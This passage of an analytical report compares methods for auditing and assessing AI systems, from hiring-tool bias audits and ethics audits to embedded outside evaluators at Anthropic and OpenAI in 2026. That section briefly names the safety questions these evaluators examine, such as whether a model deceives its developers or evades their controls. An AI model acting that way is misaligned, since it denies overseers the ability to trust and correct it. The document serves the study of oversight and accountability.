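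The researchers also note that they observed only one company, which may have given them a partial picture, and that AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctorate. The funding is a reason for caution, but many of the findings are unflattering to the company. The study is good evidence that a large company can carry out an ethics-based audit and that doing so prompts it to organise itself. It is much less clear whether the benefits justify 2,000 hours of work.

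### Are principles too vague to audit?

Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, argue that auditors should start from something other than principles. They make the common objection that principles are vague, so a company and its auditor may understand "respect for autonomy" differently. They add a less common objection that even if both agree on a definition, the auditor doesn't know what to look for, because no part of an algorithm can be singled out as the principle. They also object to bias metrics, because some are incompatible with each other and a team that picks the most convenient one can avoid the ethical thinking that an audit is supposed to prompt.

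Their alternative comes from the capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, who judge social arrangements by what people are able to do and be. A person who is fasting and a person who is starving both go without food, but only the person fasting has a choice. Whether something expands a person's choices depends on "conversion factors", the personal, social and environmental conditions that allow the person to use it. For example, a bicycle that is very useful in the Netherlands would be nearly useless in a desert.

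Ratti and Graves propose that auditors ask which conversion factors people need in order to benefit from the system, and how the developers took these into account in the data and the design. The US health care algorithm that used patients' costs as a substitute for their needs would have failed on both questions. Medical spending is a reasonable sign of illness only among people who can get care, and the developers had treated everyone as if they could.

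The audit has four steps:

1. The developers write a detailed account of how they built the system.
2. Software searches the account for passages that involve conversion factors, using terms the auditors have chosen.
3. Ethicists or social scientists inside the company study those passages.
4. The auditors and developers hold a workshop on how to change the design.

Ratti and Graves imagine a company that delivers healthy meals to people with diabetes and uses AI to choose the patients from their health records. The developers might assume that every patient has a freezer and a microwave, though homeless patients don't. They might discard scanned records because these are full of errors, and so exclude patients from poorer areas. They would also have to interpret missing test results. A patient with no results may have ignored medical advice, had no way of getting to the clinic, or been testing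 at home.

The questions also work well for the CV tool. To get a fair score, an applicant may need a CV layout the software can read, conventional job titles, and a friend who knows that it helps to repeat words from the advertisement. These have little to do with being good at the job. An auditor who compared men with women, or checked whether the employer had posted a notice, could easily miss these requirements.

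#### A defence of principles

The complaint about vagueness applies much less to a principle once the organisation has turned it into requirements. When the employer has promised an explanation within 14 days, both sides know what the auditor will look at. Some vagueness remains, as the 25 unhelpful letters showed, but an auditor can report it and the employer can make the wording more precise.

The second complaint rests on the mistaken assumption that transparency is a property of the software. Whether an employer is transparent with applicants depends mostly on what its staff tell them, and the auditor can cite the letters as evidence. The complaint is stronger for a principle like fairness, which does depend on what the software computes. Even there, the auditor can cite a requirement about error rates and a test of whether the system meets it.

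An audit based on capabilities also leaves much to the auditor's judgement. Ratti and Graves worry that they have replaced one hard-to-apply framework with another, and offer conversion factors as the solution. But the auditor still has to decide which conversion factors matter and how much of a capability is enough, and Ratti and Graves concede that Nussbaum's own threshold is unclear. Some duties also have little to do with expanding anyone's options, such as the duty to give a rejected applicant an honest reason even if it won't help with the next application.

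Ratti and Graves accept that the approaches can coexist, with principles serving mainly as a foundation for regulation and capabilities guiding developers' everyday decisions. Combining the two in a single audit might be more useful. Under the principle of fairness, the employer must give every applicant a fair reading, and asking about conversion factors shows auditors that the tool must be able to read any common CV layout. Ratti and Graves's diabetes example is imaginary, though, so it is not evidence that auditors would find more problems this way.

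### An audit that asks what a project is for

An organisation can follow all its AI principles and still run a system that benefits nobody, a problem the Impact-AI method is designed to address. Researchers at the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin developed the method for projects that claim to use AI "for good", such as tracking endangered species, but auditors can use it on other projects too. As in many bias audits, outside auditors examine a system already in use, though most of their questions would also suit an impact assessment.

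The audit assesses whether a project serves the public interest and sustainability. Theresa Züger, who leads the research, told the journalist Döbereiner that the criteria are based on universal human rights and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. The researchers believe the public has to work out through debate whether something is in the public interest, so they don't think an auditor can certify it. They want the audit to provide evidence for that debate.

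The audit method in *Impact Matters!* took about eight months to develop, with help from the campaign groups Greenpeace and Economy for the Common Good and an 11-member council from universities, civil society and industry. An audit has three phases. The auditors first read what the project has published, request its funding details and technical documents, and talk to independent experts in the field. They then hold at least four interviews, two with the project's leader and two with its technical lead. Finally, they analyse the transcripts and rate the project on 32 criteria, using a five-step colour scale from green to red.

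The interviews contain 218 questions on topics ranging from the project's goals to its energy use. Like UNESCO's questionnaire, they cover whether the team considered options without an algorithm. The auditors also ask what did not work as intended and what the team would do if money, natural resources and technical infrastructure were scarce.

The researchers tested the method on a project at their own institute, HIIG, and had used it for two audits by the time they wrote the paper. HIIG plans three case studies a year from 2025 to 2029. The main lesson so far is that even projects with similar aims, such as supporting democratic processes, needed some questions of their own. The researchers believe the results are still comparable, because most of the questions and all the criteria stay the same. That may be too optimistic for now, since they have not yet described the best and worst cases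 for each criterion, and two auditors could rate the same project yellow and green.

The method also depends heavily on what project leaders say. The auditors need the leaders' agreement to do the audit, and they interview users and other affected people only if it seems necessary. The researchers would like to add experiments on the models and data, but this will depend on how much access each project allows.

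One criterion is whether there is convincing evidence that the project achieved its intended outcomes. This is a good criterion, but interviews can't supply the evidence if nobody collected it. If the employer had no baseline for its video stage, the auditors could mark it red but could not discover the 80 missing applicants.

### Grading both the process and the results

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed a framework for outside experts to evaluate a system, ideally after every stage of its development. They call this "assurance", which covers both the development process and its results and aims to improve the system. They use "audit" for a narrower, more punitive check of the results, usually after launch. Other authors define the two words differently.

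The assessor first identifies the people in six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and members of affected communities. A chart shows how much responsibility each role has at each stage, from deciding whether the system is worth building to monitoring it in use. The assessor uses the chart to decide which questions to ask each person, and also collects data, code, models and documents.

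The next step is to grade the system on a "maturity matrix", a table that describes four levels of practice: lagging, basic, intermediate and industry-leading. Each topic has one row for the process and another for the outcome. One topic is whether the system fits the way the organisation works. Suppose the employer's team studied how recruiters choose applicants and gained their support for the CV tool. The process would get a high grade, but the outcome would be "lagging" if the recruiters' old method still worked better in every relevant way. An audit of processes alone, like AstraZeneca's, or an impact ratio could miss this problem.

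The final report gives the whole system one of four grades. The lowest means the assessor had too little access to evaluate it, so a company can't get a middling grade by withholding its records. The other three mean the system falls short of baseline expectations, meets them, or follows best practice. Kim and colleagues derived these levels from earlier tools and their own experience. They give every topic equal weight, so the matrix can be used for any system but doesn't account for careless testing doing more damage in some systems than in others.

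#### Two trials and six experts

Kim and colleagues tried the framework on two real systems. The first was a tool that tagged business documents at a large private company, which had already abandoned it. They interviewed four people there. The second was a tool to help a public agency allocate housing assistance, which was still in testing. They interviewed seven people there, including three end-users.

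The interviews revealed problems that a test of the software would have missed. The document tool existed largely because leaders wanted to show they were doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that the tool was technically feasible. Nobody had properly consulted the employees it was meant to help. One of its designers described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, an end-user wanted to know how the tool affected people later in the process but had no way of finding out.

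The researchers also presented the framework to six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance. Most thought it covered the right people and stages, and the experts generally expected experienced professionals to find it easy to learn. However, one found it too general, and another thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI. Some people in the trials, especially those without a technical background, struggled with the questions. The end-user at the housing agency doubted that people in need of housing would understand them at all.

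These results are encouraging but preliminary, as Kim and colleagues readily acknowledge. They collected no data on the two systems' outcomes, such as how well the models performed, so they tested only half of what makes the framework distinctive. They interviewed nobody from the affected communities. They also used the first trial to develop the matrix before applying it to the same system, which makes it less surprising that the matrix fitted. And the experts were judging a ten-minute presentation. A proper test would follow similar teams with and without the framework for several years and see whose systems improved more. (The accounting firm PwC, which sells AI audits, sponsors the research centre that helped fund the work.)

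A more basic obstacle is that companies may not want this scrutiny. One expert could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to it, since internal teams already know the business and the system better. Kim and colleagues agree that companies lack the incentive. They recommend that a company willing to pay for only one assessment do it at the very beginning, when deciding whether the system is worth building. At the company with the document tool, an assessor could then have asked employees whether they wanted the tool.

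## Who carries out an assessment and whom it serves

An assessor who asks employees at the outset whether they want a tool is giving advice that the company is free to ignore. Reporting to people outside the company is a different job, because applicants, customers and regulators mostly want to know whether they can believe what the company tells them, while managers want to know what to fix.

Suppose an assessor finds that the CV tool marks people down for gaps in employment. A second party would tell the employer and help it choose a remedy, and might tell no one else. A third party would compare the finding with a rule set in advance, report the result to the applicants or the regulator, and leave the remedy to the employer.

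Hasan and colleagues define an audit as involving the auditor, the organisation, and the people on whose behalf the auditor works. An assessment, by their definition, involves only the auditor and the organisation, and is a service to the organisation. An audit that a software vendor commissions to reassure its customers fits neither definition well, because the vendor is the client but the results are meant for its customers.

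Diakopoulos thinks the value of a first-party (internal) audit for holding a company to account depends on the power and independence of the unit that conducts it. If the product team examines its own product, he would call this an evaluation or "assurance" rather than an audit.

### The case for working for the client

Hasan and colleagues argue that second-party assessments are currently the main way to examine the social effects of AI systems. Few criteria for algorithms are settled, so an auditor who can only check compliance with established rules has little to check. An adviser can raise any harm that seems important, even if no law or standard mentions it.

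They also expect a client to cooperate more with an adviser than with an auditor. Assessors need developers, users and senior managers to talk to them, and miss serious risks when departments don't help. A recruiter might admit to an adviser that nobody reads past the first page of the CV tool's ranking, but be more guarded with an auditor whose job is to pass or fail the employer. The adviser could then recommend showing recruiters a random selection of lower-ranked CVs.

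Advising and auditing can also support each other. An adviser can prepare a client for an audit or build on the results of one, and auditors can learn from advisers which harms their criteria leave out.

This argument is plausible, and the audit at AstraZeneca fits it, since open questions taught those auditors more than a checklist would have. But Hasan and colleagues rely on their own experience of selling such assessments, and they don't compare what a company tells an adviser with what the same company tells an auditor. They also concede the main objection, that a second-party report gives less assurance of independence and objectivity than a third-party audit, even when the client publishes the report.

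### Why a paid assessor may not convince anyone else

The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, argues in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that outside assessment could reduce the conflicts of interest in purely internal reviews. An outside assessor whom the client chooses and pays also has conflicts. The client can pick a firm with a reputation for mild reports, and the firm knows it may lose next year's contract if its report is harsh.

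The public can be misled even if every assessor is honest, because vendors may be able to choose whether to publish their audits. In a hypothetical example, 20 vendors of hiring software each commission an audit. The auditors find 12 products fair and 8 unfair. All 12 vendors with favourable results publish them, but only one of the other 8 does. The public sees 13 audits, of which 12 (92%) are favourable, although only 60% of the 20 products passed.

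Financial auditing has a similar problem, since companies pay their own auditors. It has partly dealt with this through rules on who may audit whom, detailed standards, and laws that require many companies to publish the result even if it is unfavourable. Most assessors of AI systems have to negotiate equivalent protections in their contracts.

### What the contract has to settle

Payment is the easiest part of the arrangement to improve. A client can pay a fixed fee before it sees the findings, so that it can't withhold money over a bad result. But the assessor still has a reason to please the client if it hopes to be hired again. To remove that incentive, someone other than the client has to choose the assessor, such as a regulator that collects fees from every vendor and assigns the auditors.

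Whoever sets the scope of an assessment can determine its result before work starts. An employer that asks only about men and women will not learn how the system treats disabled applicants. Hasan and colleagues fix the scope before testing begins, which preserves what they call "some level of independence", but the client still has to agree to that scope.

The access an assessor needs depends on the question. Diakopoulos treats the ability to submit inputs and see outputs as the minimum. Some questions also require the model's internal parameters, its source code or its training data. An auditor who wants to know whether someone could remove a chatbot's safeguards by retraining it would benefit from access to the parameters. Several companies may have to cooperate, because the employer can share its own records with an auditor but only the vendor can give access to the inside of the CV tool.

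Clients have often decided whether to publish an assessment. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023), a survey of assessment methods, found that companies did not always publish their results, or even disclose that an assessment had taken place. A contract can give the assessor the right to publish, let the client correct factual errors and remove trade secrets, and set a deadline so that the client can't delay the report indefinitely.

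Somebody has to act on the findings. In second-party work the client does this, and Hasan and colleagues want a senior officer with the authority to carry out the recommendations. A third party usually depends on others to act. Diakopoulos stresses that an audit only produces information, which regulators, courts or campaigners then have to understand and use. New York's published ratios have done little for applicants, partly because the city rarely followed them up.

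The choice of assessor also affects whose priorities count. The Ada Lovelace Institute contrasts Canada's questionnaire, in which the project team judges the risks, with its own process for medical images, in which a panel of patients, doctors and nurses takes part. A patient may worry most about a risk that the project team would have ranked lowest.

### HireVue and pymetrics

Two American vendors of hiring software commissioned well-known audits at about the same time, on different terms.

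HireVue sells software that scores recorded interviews, much as the employer's video stage does. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, complained about the software to the Federal Trade Commission. HireVue hired ORCAA, a consultancy founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, a prominent critic of harmful algorithms. ORCAA examined one use of the product, ready-made assessments for people early in their careers, and asked stakeholders what worried them about it.

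HireVue announced in January 2021 that the audit had found the assessments to work as advertised on fairness and bias. It put the report on its website, but readers had to accept restrictions before they could download it. Alex Engler, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, read the report and accused HireVue of mischaracterising it. He pointed out that the audit was narrow and did not cover the facial analysis for which HireVue had been most heavily criticised. (HireVue said that it had already stopped using facial analysis in new assessments.)

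The other vendor, pymetrics, had applicants play short computer games and compared their results with those of an employer's successful staff. It promised to test each model against the four-fifths rule before an employer used it. In 2020 it paid computer scientists at Northeastern University, led by Christo Wilson, to check whether the company kept this promise. The researchers could inspect the software's source code, and they negotiated the right to publish their findings, good or bad.

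The researchers concluded that the software applied the test correctly, and published the audit as a conference paper in 2021, with several pymetrics employees as co-authors. Critics objected to the co-authorship and the payment. They also objected to the audit's scope, because the researchers had not examined whether the games could identify people who would be good at the job. Passing the four-fifths rule does not show this, since choosing applicants by lottery would also pass.

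The pymetrics terms were clearly better for the public, because other researchers could see from the paper what the team had tested and challenge it. HireVue's restrictions made it harder to notice how its announcement differed from the audit. But the right to publish did not broaden the scope of either audit. Both vendors could tell customers that outside experts had audited them, and few customers would ask what those experts had been told to examine.

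### Evaluators inside AI companies in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, two leading AI developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed to let outside evaluators work on their premises. These arrangements mostly concern safety questions, such as whether a model deceives its developers or evades their controls, and have little to do with fairness to job applicants. They are useful examples here because their terms are unusually public, including what access the evaluators got and what they may publish.

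The argument for having evaluators work inside the company is that tests of a finished model come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that a model can do damage while the company is still using it internally, long before release. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, which outsiders can't see by testing the model. An auditor who could only send CVs to the employer's tool, for example, would never learn that recruiters stop reading at the first page. The argument is sound, though Apollo Research evaluates models for deceptive behaviour and so has an interest in getting more access.

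Earlier terms were much more restrictive. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, reviewed OpenAI's safety experiments on a model that OpenAI was about to release. OpenAI set guidelines that limited the scope of the review. METR made 17 recommendations, but it needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account of the work.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR. Anthropic explained that it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it was commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors. An evaluator could see the evidence and tell the public what it showed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that METR's six-person team had Anthropic equipment and workspace.

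OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The fullest account of the terms is Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will check how well OpenAI's own tests catch behaviour such as deception. The table compares Transluce's terms with those of METR's first big study under the Anthropic arrangement, using METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

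| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Just over 11 weeks | Six weeks, from early December 2026 |
| Payment | No fee, but free use of Anthropic's models | No fee, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Access | About 15 staff interviews, and internal data on computing, staffing and AI use | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| What the company can keep out of the report | Any non-public information | Non-public information, and all results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
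| What the evaluator can disclose about the limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether important findings depended on it | Which requests OpenAI refused, and whether its restrictions affected the conclusions |

#### Does it help if nobody pays a fee?

Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR and Transluce work unpaid, which helps them meet this condition. But somebody still has to fund the work, and few organisations can afford to send staff to a company for months without a fee. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation. Anthropic and Accenture, a consultancy, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it has a reason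 to stay on good terms with AI developers.

An unpaid evaluator can still have conflicts of interest. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it were held to the standard for accountants, who generally cannot audit people they have lived with or dated. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff, and notes that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has given METR.

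METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic in public. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the argument using non-public material and concluded that the report did not adequately support it. This counts against the suspicion that friendly evaluators will approve whatever they see. But it doesn't resolve the concern about revocable access, because nobody knows how METR would behave if Anthropic threatened to withdraw that access.

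#### How much access is enough?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September 2026. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the November terms fell far short. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

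The restrictions on conversation may matter most. According to NPR, Apollo Research can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If any other employee approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. An employee with a serious complaint about a manager is unlikely to raise it under those conditions. Hasan and colleagues expect second-party work to be more open because the assessor is there to advise, but an adviser would also learn less if the client decided which employees could speak freely.

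Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, which is far more access than most auditors of hiring software can expect. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of evaluation, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. That reply is fair for a first attempt.

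The four assessors also don't all serve the same audience. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that Goodfire's work will mainly be for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use it to make improvements. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. It may be very valuable, but it is second-party, even though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. METR has more freedom. It will examine OpenAI's largest training run of a certain kind and set its own priorities within that run.

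#### What can the public check?

METR's report on Anthropic, published on 5 November, shows how publication rights work in practice. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a factor as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

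Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points. They at least know this, because METR could disclose the redactions and list the important evidence it was unable to discuss. If an employer quietly cut the worst pages from an audit of its CV tool, applicants would not know that anything was missing.

The terms Anthropic announced in October appear narrower. The journalist Sizov (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, quotes the company as saying that it cannot veto publication and can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. For the November report, however, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information.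 It is not yet clear whether the narrower categories will make much difference.

At OpenAI, Apollo Research also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently, according to an Apollo Research statement that Mowshowitz quotes. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also lets the company keep a true and damaging remark out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo Research may then say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

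### From invitation to obligation

Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison fits the access that examiners have, but not their power. A bank cannot dismiss its examiners, and a regulator can order it to change its conduct. METR can publish a critical report, but Anthropic decides what to do about it. Transluce can take a dispute to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings. This is a useful safeguard, though the committee belongs to the organisation under examination.

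American policymakers are considering ways to make outside assessment less dependent on goodwill. CDT's September survey covers state and federal legislation, executive actions and industry proposals. Some steps are still voluntary. Anthropic says that companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company can keep that pledge and still choose the evaluator and negotiate the terms. A law could go further by setting the minimum access evaluators must have, requiring publication and giving a regulator the power to act on the findings.

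Legal powers would not make the assessments reliable. CDT warns that it is still very hard to design tests that measure what assessors want to measure, or to predict how people will use a system, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said of the METR arrangement that evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, as well as access.

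## Frameworks that classify and compare the types

A law that requires outside assessment of AI systems has to specify which kind of assessment. The usual names are not precise enough for this, so several groups have tried to classify assessments more carefully. Their classifications conflict, largely because each group used a different criterion.

### Four ways to sort assessments

In 2020, the Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK sorted assessments by how much they cover and when they take place. They found that people were using two terms for four approaches.

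"Algorithm audit" could mean a bias audit or a "regulatory inspection", which checks a whole system against laws or norms. An inspector might read the code, interview developers and study how staff use the system, which requires legal powers or the company's cooperation. "Algorithmic impact assessment" could mean a risk assessment before launch or an "impact evaluation" afterwards, in which researchers study how the system has affected a population.

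The CV tool could go through all four assessments. A journalist could compare the scores it gives men and women, and a data protection regulator could inspect how the employer handles applicants' details. The employer could forecast the tool's effects before buying it, and a researcher could find out a year later who had gained or lost interviews.

Carrier and Brown's *Taxonomy* (2021), written for ForHumanity, a nonprofit that drafts audit rules for AI, distinguishes five services: audit, assurance, internal audit, assessment and consulting. It classifies them by whom the work is for and whether its criteria allow a yes-or-no answer. Under this scheme, an auditor has a professional certificate, takes no money from the company except the audit fee, and reports to the public. An auditor who wrongly declares a company compliant is liable to the people who relied on the report. Carrier and Brown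 cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which was effectively bankrupted by its liability over Enron and WorldCom. Assessors and consultants serve only the company, can teach its staff and propose remedies, and face no comparable liability.

An audit's criteria must also be "binary", meaning that an auditor can say conclusively whether the company meets them. A rule that all recruiters must take a training course is binary, even if the employer can choose between classroom and online training. The OECD's principles for trustworthy AI are not binary, so they can support an assurance but not an audit. By these standards, Carrier and Brown judged that most services examining AI systems were at best assessments or consulting, whatever their sellers called them. The strict definition helps anyone who has to rely on a report, but it also benefits ForHumanity, which certifies auditors and licenses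 audit firms.

Hasan, Brown and colleagues reduced the scheme to three categories: audit, assurance and assessment. Audits and assurances are equally independent, but an audit ends in a verdict of compliant or non-compliant, while an assurance can end in a grade or a description.

*Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021), from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a British government body, sorts types of AI assurance by whether the assessor has a standard to compare the system with. "Compliance assurance" requires one. It includes business audits, certification and formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that software meets a requirement. In "risk assurance", the assessor asks open-ended questions about how a system works and what harm it might do. It includes impact assessments, bias audits and red teaming, in which testers deliberately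 try to make a system misbehave. CDEI considers independent third parties essential for compliance assurance but optional for risk assurance.

CDEI complained that people use impact assessments to prove compliance, which makes the assessments long and burdensome, and expect compliance audits to explore harms that no standard mentions, which audits cannot do. It suggested using standards for basic quality and safety problems, which recur everywhere, and impact assessments for problems specific to one setting. For instance, a standard could require any CV software to read common file formats correctly, while an impact assessment could examine whether one employer's applicants mind a machine ranking them. The plan depends on good standards, and CDEI thought the lack of accepted ones was the main obstacle.

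Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology, starts from what an assessment is meant to achieve, because one name can cover very different aims. Red teamers looking for unforeseen harms should be a varied group with a free hand, while red teamers testing a particular safeguard may need to be specialists following a protocol. Bogen then places assessments on two scales. The first is the scope of the inquiry, which has four levels:

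| Scope | What the assessor does | Example for the CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Looks for any harm, known or not | Ask jobseekers what worries them about the tool |
| Structured | Works through a set list of harms | Check the tool against a list of human rights |
| Focused | Investigates one harm by several methods | Study the training data, the scores and the recruiters' behaviour for gender bias |
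| Specific | Applies one defined metric or requirement | Calculate the impact ratio for women |

The other scale is independence. An assessment is more independent when the company has less control over which systems the assessor examines, what the assessor may ask, and what becomes public. The two scales can vary separately.

Bogen sees a use for every level of scope but warns that moving to a specific metric too early can hide important harms. Exploratory work, however, produces results that are harder to defend, and a company exploring its own product can easily avoid awkward subjects.

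### Four instruments under each framework

The frameworks are easier to compare when applied to the same instruments. The Ada Lovelace Institute classified Canada's tool, and Hasan and colleagues classified the New York bias audit. The other entries are this report's classifications, based on each framework's criteria.

| Instrument | Ada Lovelace Institute | Hasan and colleagues | CDEI | Bogen |
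|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's questionnaire | Risk assessment | Assessment | Risk assurance | Structured, low independence |
| UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment | Risk assessment | Assessment | Risk assurance | Structured, low independence |
| New York bias audit | Bias audit | Audit | Risk assurance | Specific, medium independence |
| AstraZeneca audit | Regulatory inspection | Assessment | Between the two | Structured or focused, medium independence at most |

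The frameworks classify the Canadian and UNESCO questionnaires, which project teams fill in themselves before launch, fairly similarly, although Canada's multiple-choice questions are less open-ended than CDEI's description of risk assurance suggests. Their classifications of the two instruments that people call audits differ much more.

Hasan and colleagues cite New York's law as an example of an audit requirement, though they were writing before the city adopted its final rule. Because the law has no pass mark, the result is closer to an assurance than an audit by their own criterion. Someone could give a yes-or-no answer about whether an employer published its figures on time, but that answer would concern the employer's paperwork rather than its software.

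In 2020, the Ada Lovelace Institute wrote that the people who carried out bias audits typically had no cooperation from the company. This description does not quite fit New York either, because an auditor there works for the employer or vendor and usually relies on company records.

The AstraZeneca audit is even harder to classify. The professional services firm compared the company's practices with published principles, which looks like compliance assurance, but the principles were broad and the auditors learned most from open questions, which looks like risk assurance. Bogen mentions checks against an organisation's own policies under "structured" and checks of its procedures under "focused", and this audit did both. Hasan and colleagues say in a note that a third party carried it out, but by their main definition the work was an assessment because the firm was working for AstraZeneca.

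*AI assessments*, a 2025 paper by the professional accounting body ACCA and EY, an accounting firm that sells such work, classifies assessments by what the assessor examines. Governance assessments examine an organisation's internal controls, conformity assessments check compliance with laws or standards, and performance assessments measure qualities such as accuracy and non-discrimination. The AstraZeneca audit fits under governance and the New York audit under performance. The Canadian and UNESCO questionnaires do not clearly fit any of the three categories, because none is mainly about forecasting how a system will affect people.

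Bogen's scales are probably the most useful for interpreting a finished report, since they describe what the assessor did, whatever it was called. But they leave out timing. A prediction that disabled people will avoid the video stage could have the same scope and independence as a count of those who did, so a reader would also need the Ada Lovelace Institute's distinction between work done before and after launch.

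### Does "impact" mean a forecast or a result?

The Ada Lovelace Institute uses "impact assessment" for both forecasting effects and measuring them later. CDEI uses the term only for the forecast and calls the later study an "impact evaluation". Hasan and colleagues avoid "ethical impact assessment" because they think it suggests the actual consequences of using an algorithm. They prefer "ethical risk assessment", which covers harms whether or not they happen, though they accept that many people use "impact" in the wider sense.

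Using the term "impact assessment" for both predictions and measurements can mislead people who have to act on a report. Before launch, an employer's team might write that the video stage of its hiring process would have a "high impact" on disabled applicants. A year later, an assessor might estimate that the employer had lost 80 such applicants because of it. Both statements could appear in an impact assessment, but only the second is based on what applicants did. The easiest remedy is for assessors to label each effect as predicted or measured and give the source of the data.

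The term "algorithmic impact assessment" also doesn't specify what might be harmed. The Ada Lovelace Institute points out that it names the cause of the impact, whereas "environmental impact assessment" and "privacy impact assessment" name what might suffer. An employer could therefore assess how its CV tool affects recruiters' workload, ignore the effects on applicants, and still accurately call the result an algorithmic impact assessment.

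### Is an audit a kind of assurance?

Carrier and Brown call audit a "specialized subset of Assurance". The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) takes a similar view in its *Glossary of Terms* (2024). It describes assurance as the product of practices that give people justified confidence in a system, and an audit as one tool for producing assurance. NTIA acknowledges that companies can audit themselves but uses the word "audit" only for independent evaluations.

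Kim and colleagues also treat audit as one element of assurance, but they distinguish the two differently. They say that in business accounting, an auditor verifies a company's statements, while an assurer also examines the processes that produced them. They apply the same distinction to AI, so they take assurance to cover processes as well as results.

| Authors | What assurance is | How audit relates to it |
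|---|---|---|
| Carrier and Brown | An independent examination on behalf of outsiders | A stricter kind of assurance, with binary rules |
| Hasan and colleagues | An independent examination that can end in a grade or description | A separate category that ends in a yes or no |
| CDEI | Any method of checking compliance or exploring risk | Business audits and bias audits are both included, in different families |
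| NTIA | Justified confidence that a system works as claimed | A tool for producing that confidence |
| Kim and colleagues | A constructive evaluation of process and results | One major element, concerned with results |

Diakopoulos, by contrast, would use "assurance" to mean a product team's checks on its own product. So a vendor that advertises "AI assurance" might be offering anything from its own staff's opinion to a report for which an outside firm is legally liable.

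The most serious disagreement is over whether assurers should give advice. Kim and colleagues want them to recommend improvements and help reduce risks. Carrier and Brown leave that to assessors and consultants, and ForHumanity's licences forbid a firm from auditing a company it has advised in the past 12 months. Their concern is that a firm that told an employer how to fix its CV tool would later have to judge its own advice.

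The two positions suit different readers. An employer that wants a better tool gains from an expert who stays with the project and knows its history. An applicant deciding whether to trust the employer's claims has more reason to want an assessor who had no part in repairing the tool. Kim and colleagues hope that one outside assessor can serve both, but their two trials did not test this, because nobody outside the organisations had to rely on the results.

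People also disagree about whether testing a system's outputs counts as an "audit". *Putting AI ethics to work*, by Ayling and Chapman, classifies software for testing data or models for bias as a technical tool and not an audit, on the grounds that an audit traditionally follows a systematic process with third-party verification. They see the test results as evidence that an auditor could use. If an employer compared interview rates once and announced that its CV tool had "passed an audit", many bias testers would accept that use of the word, but many financial auditors would not.

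### What 39 ethics tools contained

Ayling and Chapman had to settle these definitions before counting anything. They wanted to know whether the new AI ethics tools used the methods other fields had found necessary. One of them had trained to audit companies' environmental management. They drew their list of methods from environmental, privacy and human rights assessment, and from financial auditing.

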